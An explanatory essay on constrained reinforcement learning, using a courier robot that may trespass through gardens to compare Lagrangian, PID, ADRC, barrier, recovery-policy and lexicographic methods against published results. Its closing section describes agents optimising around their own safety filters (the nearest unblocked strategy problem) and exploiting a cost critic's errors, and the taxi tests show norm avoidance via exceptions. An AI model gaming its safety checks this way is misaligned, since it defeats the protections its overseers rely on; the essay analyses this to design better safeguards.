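Suppose the courier currently crosses the garden on 40% of trips and takes the pavement on the rest. Its average return is 8.8 and its average cost 0.092, so crossing has an advantage of 1.2 in return and 0.108 in cost. The combined advantage is 0.66 at λ = 5, so the update makes crossing more probable, but at λ = 20 it falls to −0.96 and crossing becomes less probable.

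A common version, PPO-Lagrangian, builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far the policy moves in one round. PPO divides each action's new probability by its old one and ignores any benefit from moving this ratio more than, say, 20% away from 1. The courier would gain nothing by raising its garden probability from 0.4 to more than 0.48. *CSPO* applies such a limit to both reward and cost, and it uses the more pessimistic estimate for each, which is the lower of the limited and unlimited estimates for reward and the higher for cost.

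The program can update λ by comparing the measured average cost of the latest episodes with d, without using the cost critic. If the critic underestimates costs by a constant factor, λ therefore rises to compensate.

A large λ also makes the whole policy update larger. To prevent this, *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) weights the reward by 1/(1 + λ) and the cost by λ/(1 + λ). It also rescales the cost's part of the update to the size of the reward's part, so that the two have equal influence at λ = 1. With these changes, λ is no longer a penalty measured in units of return, so a designer cannot compare it with a fixed penalty.

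### Why a suitable price exists

For the courier, the lowest D(λ) equals the best return within the budget. A difference between the two is called a duality gap. Spoor and colleagues credit Paternain and colleagues (2019) with proving that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap, so adjusting λ can in principle solve the constrained problem exactly.

Plotting each policy as a point, with its expected cost on the horizontal axis and its return on the vertical axis, shows why. The courier's routes are at (0, 5), (0.02, 8) and (0.2, 10). A courier that chooses among them at random can reach any point in the triangle with these corners. A line of slope λ can touch the triangle's upper edge at any budget, even one that doesn't match the expected cost of any single route. Without random policies, only the three corners remain, so the best return within the budget is 8. The lowest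 D(λ) is still 8.33, which leaves a gap of 0.33.

The argument also works for longer tasks. Expected return and cost depend only on how often the agent takes each action in each state, and a randomized policy can produce any weighted average of two policies' frequencies.

The result depends on several conditions:

- The agent can use any random policy. A neural network of fixed size can represent only some policies, so the shape may have dents that no line can touch.
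- Some policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget. If roadworks closed the long way and the budget were 0.01, the courier could do no better than the pavement's 0.02, and λ would grow forever.
- Returns and costs are finite, and the constraint applies to the expected total cost.

To make use of the result, the program must also find the best policy at each λ, which deep reinforcement learning rarely guarantees.

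Even then, the result concerns values and does not single out a safe policy, because the garden and the pavement still tie at 11.1. A courier trained with exactly the right penalty may therefore cross the garden on every trip. So Spoor and colleagues are not quite right when they state that the unconstrained problem with the optimal multiplier is equivalent to the constrained one.

### The courier's multiplier keeps moving

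Suppose the courier always takes the route that is best at the current λ, and the program updates λ after each round with η = 20. A round in the garden adds 20 × (0.2 − 0.05) = 3 to λ, and a round on the pavement subtracts 20 × (0.05 − 0.02) = 0.6.

| Rounds | λ during each round | Route | Change in λ per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0, 3, 6, 9 | Private garden | +3 |
| 5 and 6 | 12, 11.4 | Pavement | −0.6 |
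| 7 | 10.8 | Private garden | +3 |
| 8 to 12 | 13.8, 13.2, 12.6, 12, 11.4 | Pavement | −0.6 |
| 13 | 10.8 | Private garden | +3 |

From round 7 on, the courier repeats a cycle of one round in the garden and five on the pavement. Over a full cycle its average return is 8.33 and its average expected cost is 0.05, the same as the optimal lottery. The update itself keeps the average close to the budget. Each round adds at least η(J_C − d) to λ, so if λ starts at 0 and ends at λ_T after T rounds,

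average of J_C ≤ d + λ_T/(ηT)

In this example λ never exceeds 13.8, so after 100 rounds the average expected cost is at most 0.057, and the excess continues to shrink.

However, designers usually deploy the policy from the last round. If training stops at an arbitrary point in the cycle, there is a one in six chance that this policy always crosses the garden, with a violation rate of 20%, four times the budget. Otherwise it always takes the pavement, which leaves some of the budget unused. To get the optimal policy, the designer would have to store the policies from a whole cycle and draw one at random before each trip. It is simpler to keep the latest policy that met the budget, but this lowers the return by a third of a point.

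Changing the step size does not stop the switching. With η = 2, λ stays closer to 11.1, but the courier spends its first 38 rounds in the garden. With η = 2,000, one round in the garden pushes λ to 300. The courier then goes the long way twice and takes the pavement twice before it crosses the garden again. Its average cost is 0.048, but its average return drops to 7.2.

Neural network policies can learn mixtures because they change gradually, but they tend to overshoot. Let x be the share of trips through the garden, with the rest on the pavement. The policy update moves x in proportion to 2 − 0.18λ, and the penalty update moves λ in proportion to 0.18(x − 1/6). As x falls from 1 towards 1/6, λ keeps rising, so λ is well above 11.1 when x reaches 1/6, and x keeps falling. λ then starts to fall, but x recovers only once λ is below 11.1. With small steps, x and λ circle the optimum like a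 weight on a frictionless spring, and the policy exceeds the budget during part of every cycle.

### Reacting faster to violations

The ordinary update adds up all past excesses, which control engineers call integral control. A proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which Stooke and colleagues introduced for this purpose in 2020, adds two terms:

λ = max( 0, K_P × excess + K_I × sum of excesses + K_D × rise )

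The excess is J_C − d in the latest round, and the program keeps the sum at or above zero. The rise is the increase in cost since the previous round, or 0 if the cost fell. In the spring analogy, the proportional term acts as friction because it raises the penalty weight when x is above 1/6 and removes that increase as x approaches 1/6. The derivative term raises the penalty weight while the cost is rising, possibly before the cost reaches the limit.

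The designer now has three coefficients to set, and poor choices can make the results worse. With K_I = 20 and K_P = 50, a courier that always takes the best route first switches to the pavement in round 3 instead of round 5. The proportional term then turns negative and λ drops to 3.9, so the courier returns to the garden in round 4. The derivative term can also react to random variation. If the program measures 50 trips on the pavement per round, about 36% of rounds have no violation and 26% have two or more, so the measured cost often rises although the policy is unchanged.

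*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different technique, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC). It treats noise, shifts in the policy and everything else that moves the cost unpredictably as a single disturbance. A small running calculation, called an observer, estimates this disturbance from recent costs, and the multiplier offsets it.

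The method also replaces the fixed budget with a target that starts at the agent's current cost and moves smoothly to d. If the courier's cost starts at 0.2 and is not yet changing, the target after t rounds is

0.05 + 0.15(1 + ct)e^(−ct)

where c sets the speed. With c = 0.1, the target is still 0.16 after 10 rounds and reaches 0.056 after 50. This avoids a sudden jump in λ, but the program deliberately tolerates violations early in training. That is harmless in a simulator, but less so if the robot trains among real gardens.

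The ADRC update has the same form as PID when the target is constant. ADRC adds a moving target and a rule for choosing the coefficients. The rule gives a minimum observer speed that guarantees stability if the designer has bounds on how strongly and how fast the disturbance can vary, but these bounds are seldom known for a neural network in training. ADRC is meant to improve on the ordinary and PID updates. On benchmark tasks, the paper reports best-case reductions of 74% in violation rates, 89% in the size of violations and 67% in average cost, with competitive returns.

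### Adding a squared penalty

An augmented Lagrangian adds a squared penalty to the multiplier's linear one. Squared penalties on their own left the courier slightly over its budget, and the multiplier removes this remainder. Dai, Ji and colleagues, in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2023, apply the idea to PPO and call the result APPO. In each round the agent maximises

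J_R(π) − (σ/2) × [ max( 0, λ/σ + J_C(π) − d )² − λ²/σ² ]

where σ sets the strength of the squared part. The program then updates λ with σ as the step size.

For the courier with σ = 20, λ climbs through 0, 3, 6 and 9 as before. At 9, the squared part makes a random mixture of routes better than any single route, and the best policy crosses the garden on about 75% of trips. Its expected cost exceeds the budget by 0.106, which raises λ by 2.1, to 11.1. From the next round on, the best policy crosses on exactly one trip in six and λ stops moving. The routes no longer tie because the squared penalty depends on the policy's average cost, so mixtures don't score the same as the routes they combine.

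The example assumes that the program finds the best lottery in every round and knows its exact cost. With estimated costs, an error of 0.01 changes the effective price by 0.01σ, so a large σ amplifies noise. Dai and colleagues prove that, for some large enough finite σ, the augmented problem has the same solutions as the original. Since nobody knows in advance how large σ must be, their program increases it while violations remain large.

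APPO was tested against seven other methods, including the ordinary multiplier update and PID, on eight tasks. Its average cost was within the limit on all eight, and on seven, counting one tie, it had the highest return of the methods within the limit. But on one navigation task with a limit of 25, the 95% interval for its cost was 23.9 ± 52.3, so an average below the limit is weak evidence that a single run will stay below it.

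CSPO keeps the ordinary multiplier update and adds a squared penalty only above the budget, scaled by how strongly the expected cost responds to changes in the policy. While the policy is over budget, the effective price is

λ + α( J_C − d )/G²

where G is the length of the cost's gradient. The shortest distance back to the budget is roughly (J_C − d)/G. If the courier always crosses the garden, the excess is 0.15 and the cost changes by 0.18 per unit of x, which gives a distance of 0.83, exactly the distance from x = 1 to x = 1/6. The parameter α is the share of this distance that the correction aims to cover in one step. Where the cost responds strongly, a small step is enough, and a uniform penalty would overshoot.

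*CSPO* compares its method with 11 others on nine tasks, using a cost limit of 25 and five random seeds. CSPO's average cost was within the limit on every task, while PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on four. The paper claims the best returns among compliant methods on all four navigation tasks and competitive returns elsewhere. It also describes CSPO as consistently best on the locomotion tasks, but in its own results for HalfCheetah, a running task, at least four compliant methods had higher returns, the best of them 2,871 against CSPO's 2,008.

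When CSPO exceeded the limit, it recovered within a few rounds. For a four-legged robot, recovery took an average of 3.6 rounds where the cost responded weakly and 5.3 where it responded strongly, with almost no loss of return. The method adds another parameter to tune, α, which the researchers set to 0.85 for locomotion and 0.3 for navigation. They also propose setting α in proportion to the current excess. They acknowledge that estimates of G become noisy when costs are sparse. This is a serious limitation for rights violations, which should be rare.

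### Penalising before the limit

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, use a barrier, a penalty that begins below the limit and rises steeply as the policy approaches it. They call the method PCPO, an abbreviation it shares with an older projection method. With g = J_C − d, the penalty is

−(1/τ) log(−g) while g ≤ −1/τ², and a straight line of slope τ beyond that point

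where the designer chooses τ. The effective price per unit of cost is the slope of the penalty. Below the limit it is 1 divided by τ times the unused budget, so it rises as the budget runs out, up to a maximum of τ.

With τ = 20, the courier's penalty weight reaches 11.1 when 0.0045 of the budget is left, at an expected cost of 0.0455 and a return of 8.28. The barrier lowers its return by 0.05, which is 1/τ. Yang and colleagues prove a bound of this form on the duality gap: the number of constraints divided by τ, plus a term for a bonus they add to encourage exploration near the limit.

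A larger τ reduces this loss but makes the penalty change more abruptly near the limit. A small τ can fail completely: with τ = 10, the penalty never reaches 11.1, so the courier crosses the garden on every trip. The designer has to choose a τ above the right multiplier, which again requires some knowledge of returns and risks.

Yang and colleagues also state that Lagrangian methods' total violations exceed PCPO's by an amount that grows without limit as training continues. This cannot be true in general, because neither method violates a loose enough budget.

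Yang and colleagues' main experiment compared PCPO with six other methods on four simulated robots with speed limits, using six seeds. PCPO's average cost was below the limit on all four tasks, and it had the highest return among methods within the limit. Another barrier method had higher returns on two tasks but exceeded the limit on both. A Lagrangian method without a barrier exceeded the limit on three of the four tasks. Each limit was half the cost of an unconstrained agent, which allowed hundreds of units of cost per episode, so the results may not carry over to limits close to zero.

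### A multiplier for every state

A single multiplier controls only the average cost over all starting points. Suppose the courier works in four neighbourhoods equally often. If it always crosses gardens in one and never commits a violation in the other three, its average cost is 0.2/4 = 0.05, which meets the budget even though one neighbourhood bears all the violations. A separate multiplier for each neighbourhood could raise the penalty only where it is needed.

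When states are continuous, a neural network has to output the multipliers, which makes oscillation worse. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. Raising the multiplier near a hazard also raises it in similar but safe states. Once the policy avoids the hazard, the network trains mostly on other states and may no longer output the penalty that kept the agent away.

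Their method, ALaM, adds a squared penalty and changes how the network learns. The usual approach adjusts the network's weights directly in response to violations. ALaM first computes a target for each state,

target(s) = max( 0, λ(s) + ρF(s) )

where F(s) is the expected future cost from state s and ρ is the strength of the squared penalty. It then trains the network to match these targets. In a separate test, replacing this step with the usual approach made training less stable.

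Zhang and colleagues tested ALaM on eight tasks with five seeds, against seven methods that included single multipliers, PID, an adaptation of APPO and an earlier multiplier network. They claim that ALaM achieved the best overall combination of return and cost, with smaller swings during training. The tests allowed a predicted cost of up to 0.1 per state because a limit of zero made policies too cautious.

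The multipliers also form a map of risk that people can inspect. In one task, the multipliers around the obstacles rose when the simulated robot moved faster, because it needed more distance to brake. Those inside the obstacles fell, because the robot would leave sooner. The earlier network marked almost the whole area as dangerous at high speed.

ALaM needs an additional network and depends more heavily on the cost critic, because it needs a cost forecast for every state and cannot use the average cost of recent episodes. The proof that it reaches the optimal policy assumes that the return is concave and the cost convex in the policy, that the networks are exact and that the environment is deterministic. The argument about averaging frequencies establishes the required concavity and convexity for ordinary budgets, but the researchers say it is difficult to extend to a constraint in every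 state.

### Fixed and adjusted multipliers in 2,480 runs

Each of these papers introduces a method and compares it with others, but Spoor and colleagues, in a paper revised in March 2026, examined standard Lagrangian methods. They used PPO on eight simulated tasks. In four, a simple robot moves around a plane and avoids hazards. In the other four, a one-legged, two-legged or four-legged robot or a running "half-cheetah" moves forward under a speed limit.

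For each task, they first trained agents with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10. From the results, they drew a curve of return against cost and picked the fixed multiplier that should just meet each cost limit. Then they trained agents with this fixed multiplier, the ordinary gradient update and a PID update, at two cost limits per task. With ten seeds per setting, this makes 8 × (25 + 3 × 2) × 10 = 2,480 runs of 35 million steps each.

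The table shows the number of tasks on which each method's average cost over the last 5% of training exceeded the limit. The last column shows how often each method had the highest return among the methods within the limit.

| Multiplier | Navigation, limit 10 | Navigation, limit 25 | Speed, limit 25 | Speed, limit 400 | Over the limit, of 16 | Best within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
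| Fixed | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Gradient | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 | 7 |
| PID | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 7 | 6 |

Of the 48 average costs, 18 were above their limit. Some exceeded it only slightly, such as 25.35 with a limit of 25, but PID reached 27.5 on a navigation task with a limit of 10. In one of the 16 settings, no method met the limit. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no update is consistently best. On the navigation tasks, the gradient update won three of four comparisons at the tighter limit and PID won three of four at the looser one, so testing only one limit can make either method look better.

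The fixed multiplier did poorly even though finding it took 250 runs per task. On a task where the robot circles an area, the fixed multiplier for a limit of 25 produced a cost of only 4.8. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to smoothing the curves from which they read the multipliers. Results also varied widely between random seeds. For the half-cheetah with a limit of 400, the fixed multiplier's average cost was 284 with a standard deviation of 428, so some runs far exceeded the limit even though the average was within it.

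The slope of each curve is the extra return per unit of extra cost, the same quantity as the courier's 11.1. On the circling task, the curve was steep up to a cost of about 20 and nearly flat beyond. For the one-legged robot, it was steep up to about 25, flatter up to 300, and then steep again. The robot's curve would not have this shape if every policy were optimal, because choosing at random between a policy before the flat stretch and one after it would do better than the policies in between. Either training failed to find the best policies or averaging over seeds distorted the curve.

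The comparison tests only one PID setting, without the derivative term. As the paper writes the two rules, PID's integral coefficient, 0.0001, is also 350 times smaller than the gradient update's step size, so PID may have been slow to correct violations. A method's setup can matter more than the choice of method. On the navigation task Point Goal, with a cost limit of 25, PID had a return of 24.7 and a cost of 30.8 in this study. In *CSPO*, it had a return of 6.4 and a cost of 25.1 on what appears to be the same task and with the same software library. Claims of improvement over PID therefore need a well-tuned PID baseline.

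Because single runs vary so much, Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. For the courier, training with a budget of 0.03 would reduce the share of rounds in which it crosses the garden from 1 in 6 to 1 in 18. But if training stopped in one of those rounds, the deployed robot would still cross the garden on every trip.

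## Using the cost value to rule actions in or out

A multiplier controls a policy's average cost, but it cannot stop the robot from crossing the garden on a particular trip. To do that, the program has to check Q_C whenever the agent chooses an action. It can reject actions whose Q_C is too high, switch to a second policy, or compare actions by Q_C before comparing their returns.

### A threshold on the forecast

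The simplest rule takes three steps:

1. The cost critic estimates Q_C for every available action.
2. The program removes each action whose estimate is above a threshold ε.
3. The agent picks the remaining action with the highest Q_R.

At ε = 0.05, this veto makes the courier take the pavement. The designer does not have to set the size of a penalty for violations, and so does not need to know the highest return the task can bring.

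The rule treats all actions below the threshold as equally acceptable. If a back alley had a return of 8.1 and a violation probability of 0.049, the courier would choose it over the pavement, gaining a tenth of a point in return but more than doubling the risk. A designer can prevent this by also subtracting a penalty for risks below the threshold.

The threshold ε limits the probability of a violation only if the critic is accurate and does not discount. With discounting, ε also determines how near a violation must be before the agent rules out an action. If γ = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, a collision that is certain to happen in six steps has an estimated value of 0.8⁶, or about 0.26, which is below ε, so the agent allows the action. It would first rule out an action when the collision is five steps away, which may be too late to brake.

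### Handing over to a recovery policy

A policy trained for reward may be poor at getting out of danger. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, therefore train two policies. The task policy maximises reward, and the recovery policy minimises Q_C. At each step:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
2. If the critic's estimate for this action is at most ε, the agent carries it out.
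3. Otherwise the recovery policy chooses the action.
4. The program stores the action that the agent carried out, with its cost, to train the critic and the recovery policy.
5. It stores the action that the task policy proposed, with the reward and next state that followed, to train the task policy.

The critic learns from the behaviour of the two policies together, so its forecasts assume that the recovery policy will step in when needed.

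The fifth step records the action that the task policy proposed, which may not be the one the agent took. Suppose the task policy proposes the garden, but the recovery policy sends the courier the long way because that route has the lowest Q_C, and the trip returns 5. If the program records this as "garden, 5", the task policy learns that proposing the garden is worth less than proposing the pavement, which returns 8. If the program records "long way, 5", the task policy never learns what happens when it proposes the garden. Its estimate for the garden may stay at 10, and the courier would then go the long way on every trip. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that without this relabelling their agent rarely completed its task.

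They tested the method on six simulated tasks, such as steering through a maze and pulling a block out of a group without toppling the others. They also tested it on a surgical robot arm that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. Their score was the number of successes during training divided by the number of violations, with 1 added to each. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method in simulation and 3 times as high on the robot. The other methods tested in simulation included a fixed penalty, several Lagrangian methods and the safety critic of Srinivasan and colleagues, and the researchers tuned all of them for the same score.

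Before this training began, the researchers gave the critic recorded steps that included violations. For the block task, they supplied 20,000 steps, 363 of them in violation. The score leaves these violations out, so it understates the total, but the comparison between methods with a critic is fair because all of them received the same records. Performance was much worse without the records, although 1,000 steps were enough for good results on the block task.

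The thresholds in these experiments ranged from 0.05 to 0.35, with discount factors between 0.5 and 0.85. With these settings, a violation that is certain to happen triggers the recovery policy only once it is within two to eight steps, depending on the task. The thresholds therefore warned of nearby violations but did not limit the probability of a violation over a whole episode. A higher discount factor would give earlier warning, but when it was too high, the critic's forecasts were high across so much of the maze that they hardly distinguished safe from unsafe positions.

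### An override compared with a Lagrangian agent

In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) compared an override with a Lagrangian agent under the same limit. They trained agents to balance a pendulum, balance a pole on a cart and keep a simulated quadrotor hovering. The agent chooses a control input and how long to wait before the next one. Longer waits reduce communication but give the system more time to fall over.

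Their override does not use a learned Q_C. It predicts a critical quantity, such as the pendulum's angle q, from the equations of motion:

predicted q = q + τq̇ + ½τ²q̈

Here τ is the chosen waiting time, q̇ is the speed at which the angle changes and q̈ is its acceleration. If the prediction exceeds a threshold, a conventional controller takes over and uses the shortest waiting time. The researchers set the threshold below the angle at which this controller would reach its force limit, with a margin of 1.9 degrees for the pendulum.

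The Lagrangian agent violated the hard limit at rates of up to 35%, even when the researchers selected its best version from training. It also waited 21% to 52% less between control inputs than the agent with the override, so the violations brought no gain in efficiency. This result is expected from a method that constrains only the average, whereas the override checks every decision and replaces those that would cross the limit.

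This protection is guaranteed only for a linear approximation of each system, and only if the backup controller's command stays within the available force. Under these conditions, the backup never moves the system further from balance, according to a standard measure. The proof does not apply to a more complex quadrotor that the researchers also tested, although an agent trained on it never triggered the override in testing.

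The override can look just one step ahead because the backup controller can still recover from any state inside the threshold. A courier robot can't use equations of motion to predict whether a garden owner will object, so it has to rely on a learned forecast. It may still have a dependable backup, such as stopping on the pavement. In that case, the threshold should be low enough for the robot to stop before it reaches the garden.

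### Strict priority

Some requirements ask for the fewest possible violations, whatever the effect on the task. The agent can then use Q_C and Q_R in strict order:

1. It keeps only the actions with the lowest Q_C.
2. Among these, it picks the action with the highest Q_R.

Philosophers and computer scientists call this a lexicographic rule, because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second. The courier takes the long route because it is the only one with a Q_C of 0. It would do so even if the probability of a violation on the pavement were one in a million.

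*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses this rule in what it calls norm-guided reinforcement learning. The cost signal comes from a logic program that takes the facts of the current situation and a list of norms, and uses a theorem prover to work out whether the norms forbid the agent's action. If they do, the agent incurs a fixed cost.

Neufeld's example is a version of Pac-Man in which the player must always be benevolent. The program derives the ban on eating ghosts from two further rules, that eating a person is not benevolent and that eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. Designers can add exceptions in the same language. When Neufeld added an explicit permission to eat the ghost, the trained agent went back to eating as many ghosts as an agent without norms.

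Under strict priority, the size of the cost doesn't matter. If the designer counts every violation as 10 instead of 1, all forecasts grow tenfold but stay in the same order. Neufeld proves that the policies with the fewest expected violations are therefore the same for any size of cost. The designer doesn't have to choose a penalty if all violations are equally serious, but still has to weight or rank violations that differ in seriousness.

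If some policy avoids all violations, a sufficiently large weight on the cost has the same effect as strict priority. Neufeld tested an agent with each method, and both learned the same policy. Strict priority has the advantage of not requiring a search for the right weight.

As with a penalty, both forecasts have to assume the same future behaviour. Otherwise an agent could accept a job for a reward that the rule will later prevent it from collecting.

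### Adding a tolerance

Strict priority can depend on tiny differences in Q_C, which a learned critic cannot estimate reliably. Suppose two routes are both perfectly safe, but the critic estimates Q_C as 0.001 for the first and 0.002 for the second. The agent takes the first, even if the second yields twice as much reward.

Alcaraz proposes δ-lexicographic selection, which keeps every action whose Q_C is within a tolerance δ of the lowest. This δ is not the tolerated violation probability. With a tolerance of 0.05, the courier keeps the pavement and the long way, then takes the pavement. With a tolerance of 0.2, it also keeps the garden, then crosses it.

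For the courier, a tolerance of 0.05 has the same effect as a threshold of 0.05, because the safest route has no risk. The two rules differ when every route is risky. Suppose a street festival raises the violation probability to 0.3 on the long way, 0.32 on the pavement and 0.6 through the garden. No route meets the threshold. The tolerance still allows the long way and the pavement, because it limits only how far a route's risk can exceed the lowest available risk. It therefore does not limit the total risk.

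A small tolerance on each decision can also add up to a large one over an episode. If the agent makes ten decisions and each may add 0.05 to the lowest achievable cost, the total can be 0.5 above that minimum.

Alcaraz also suggests setting the tolerance as a percentage of the range between the best and worst forecasts. The flaw is that adding a worse option can allow an action that was previously ruled out. At 25%, the courier's range of 0.2 gives a tolerance of 0.05, so the courier takes the pavement. If a map update only adds a motorway where a violation is certain, the range becomes 1 and the tolerance 0.25, so the courier crosses the garden.

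### The taxi tests

Alcaraz tested strict priority and the version with a tolerance in a simulated taxi on a 10-by-10 grid. The taxi has to collect a passenger and drive to a building. It must not drive on the pavement, speed, or stop on the road, but these rules have exceptions. A program represents the taxi company and the police as sets of arguments, and uses these to determine whether an exception applies.

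One passenger waits on the road, where stopping may count as a violation, and another waits at a parking space, where picking them up carries a 5-point penalty. Each agent trained for 2 million steps.

In the basic version, the taxi reached a return of 77 without violations, out of a possible 79. It lost the 2 points because it could not observe when the morning would end, which was also when a rule about stopping would lapse. In a second version, which rewards the pick-up and removes the penalty for waiting, the taxi reached 140.5, the highest possible return without a violation, by waiting until evening, when an exception allowed it to speed. Neither selection rule prevents this kind of norm avoidance.

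In the last version, a shortcut across a single pavement square saves a lot of time. The strict agent did not take it, but an agent with a tolerance of 1 did, committing one violation and earning a higher return.

These tests confirm that the rules work as Alcaraz intended. They do not show whether the rules are better than a fixed penalty or a Lagrangian method, because Alcaraz tested neither. The setting is also small enough for an agent to store its forecasts in a table and visit most situations many times.

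Alcaraz recommends leaving violations undiscounted when episodes are sure to end, although the tests used γ = 0.99 for both forecasts. The recommendation is sound, particularly for strict priority. Discounting gives an unavoidable violation a lower forecast if it comes later, so the agent would put it off for as long as possible, regardless of how the delay affects its task.

### Keeping track of the remaining budget

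If the requirement limits the total cost of each episode, the right action depends on the costs so far. The designer can make this information part of the state:

1. The program starts each episode with a remaining budget b equal to the limit.
2. After each step it subtracts the cost, so b becomes b − c.
3. The policy and both critics receive b along with the rest of the state.
4. The program forbids any action that could take b below zero, or gives a large penalty if this happens.

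*Saute RL* combines such a state with a penalty. Unlike an ordinary penalty on expected cost, this penalty can depend on whether the current episode has exceeded its limit.

For example, suppose the courier makes two trips a day, violations no longer end an episode, and the company allows at most one violation per day. On the second trip, the courier can cross the garden if it still has its allowance, and otherwise has to go the long way. The total expected returns for the day are:

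- garden first: 10 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 19
- pavement first: 8 + 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 5 = 17.9
- long way first: 5 + 10 = 15.

The courier crosses the garden on its first trip and crosses again on the second only if the first crossing caused no violation, so it never commits two violations in a day. A courier that does not keep count of violations can guarantee this only by going the long way on one of the two trips, which limits its return to 15.

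But the courier now commits a violation on 36% of days, because it treats the budget as permission to do so. If the cost measures trespass, the first victim each day has no protection, so the designer would have to set the limit at zero.

A larger state also makes learning harder because the critics have to learn a forecast for every level of the remaining budget. If the agent is usually careful, the training data will contain few examples in which the budget is nearly used up.

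### Multiplying the reward by a safety estimate

Another approach multiplies the reward by a weight between 0 and 1 that falls as the predicted cost rises. A dangerous action then earns little, even if its original reward is large. Zhang and Guo's *Safety Modulation* adjusts rewards with a weight based on costs.

The courier robot's route depends on how the weight falls as Q_C rises. Multiplying its returns by 1 − Q_C gives 8 for the garden, 7.84 for the pavement and 5 for the long way, so the robot crosses the garden. If the weight is instead 1 for Q_C up to 0.05 and 0 above that, the values are 0, 8 and 5, so it takes the pavement.

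Alcaraz has two objections to setting the reward to zero after a violation. The first is that this improves a negative reward. Suppose the courier loses a point per minute and earns nothing for the delivery, so that the garden returns −2, the pavement −4 and the long way −7. The second weight raises the garden's value to 0, which makes the garden even more attractive. The second objection is that two violations count no worse than one, since zero multiplied by zero is still zero, so an agent that has committed one violation loses nothing by committing another.

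A factor of one half instead of zero deals with the second objection, because two violations leave a quarter of the reward. It does not deal with the first, because halving a reward of −4 raises it to −2. The designer could add a constant to make all rewards positive, but if the agent receives rewards at every step, the constant also rewards it for taking longer. Multiplication also has no effect when the reward is zero. A separate cost forecast avoids these problems because it does not depend on the sign or size of the reward.

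### When no action passes

A threshold needs a rule for what to do when every action is above it. As Thananjeyan and colleagues describe it, Srinivasan and colleagues' filter draws actions from the policy until one passes, so the search never ends if none does. Alcaraz describes a rule that instead selects the action with the lowest forecast. When a system is unsure whether its plan is permissible, Bajgar and Horenovsky want it to ask a human or, where that is safe, to do nothing.

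The right fallback depends on the situation. A courier at the depot can wait for instructions, but one halfway across a busy road should take the least risky way off it.

Choosing the lowest forecast also requires a cost signal that distinguishes between bad options. Suppose the courier can stay out of the garden, cross it and tell the owner, or cross it and say nothing. Telling the owner is better than saying nothing, but if both crossings count as one trespass, an agent left with only those two options will pick the one with the higher return. Neufeld discusses this as the problem of contrary-to-duty obligations, which are duties that apply after someone has broken another norm. The norm-guided agent does not handle them well because it receives the same cost for every forbidden action. An earlier version of the logic program can score actions by how much of the norm system they violate,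 and Neufeld suggests graded costs as a possible remedy.

### When the forecast is wrong

If the critic forecasts too high a cost, the filter blocks a safe action. The agent then never tries that action, so it collects no evidence that the forecast is wrong, and the error can last indefinitely. If the forecast is too low, the agent carries out a dangerous action. The resulting violations may correct the critic, but only after the harm has occurred.

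The more risky options an agent has, the more likely the critic is to wrongly pass at least one. Suppose 20 risky routes all have higher returns than the safe ones, and the critic has a 5% chance of wrongly passing each. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one risky route passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The agent then chooses a risky route over the safe ones.

The critic is also least reliable in places the agent has only recently started to visit. As the task policy improves, the agent reaches new places, so a filter that worked early in training may become less accurate later. Bajgar and Horenovsky ask for forecasts whose low estimates people can trust, ideally with a guaranteed limit on the error. They mention Bayesian methods, which represent the uncertainty of an estimate, but note doubts about whether such methods work for large systems.

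To find where their method failed, Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded whether the recovery policy was already in control at each violation. If it was, the critic had detected the danger, but either too late or without a recovery policy good enough to escape it. Otherwise, the critic had failed to detect the danger. The table covers both recovery policies that learn directly from experience and those that plan with a learned model of the environment.

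| Task | Recovery active, learned directly | Recovery active, planned with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Pulling out a block | 95% | 98% |
| Pulling out a block near a moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |
| Maze seen through a camera | 72% | 58% |
| Surgical robot seen through a camera | 0% | not tested |

On the first two tasks, most failures came after the alarm. An earlier alarm or a better recovery policy might have prevented them, and the researchers suggest that the system could call a human supervisor once the alarm is raised. On the surgical robot, the critic missed the danger every time, so a better recovery policy would not have helped. The camera and the moving obstacle seem to have made danger harder to predict, which is a worrying result for the use of robots among people.

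### Should the agent be trained to avoid violations as well?

Recovery RL does not penalize its task policy for violations. The policy can lose later rewards because a violation ends the episode, but otherwise the critic and the recovery policy handle safety. Bajgar and Horenovsky warn against this kind of design. Their "No Adversarial Optimization" principle is that a system should not put strong effort into overcoming its own protection of rights.

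They argue that an agent trained only on its task treats the filter as an obstacle. If the filter blocks the best plan, the agent can earn more reward by finding the most similar plan that the filter allows. They call this the nearest unblocked strategy problem, a term from Yudkowsky. Suppose the courier's critic recognises private gardens by their fences. Training for reward will steer the courier towards gardens without fences because those routes earn more reward. This can happen without the courier intending to deceive anyone. The better the agent is at searching, the more of these gaps in the filter it will find.

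An alternative proposal is to train the system on a joint reward, which combines the task reward with the penalty for violations, so that avoiding violations is part of the goal. Under this proposal, general rights are preferable to narrow technical rules, because a plan can follow the letter of a narrow rule and still defeat its purpose.

A joint reward still leaves an incentive to exploit the critic's errors. If the critic gives an unfenced garden a Q_C of 0 instead of 0.2, an agent that maximises Q_R − 20Q_C values the crossing at 10 instead of 6, and takes it. The joint reward helps if its penalty comes from actual violations rather than the critic's estimate, because the agent then loses points whenever someone reports a trespass that the critic missed. If nobody reports it, neither approach works.

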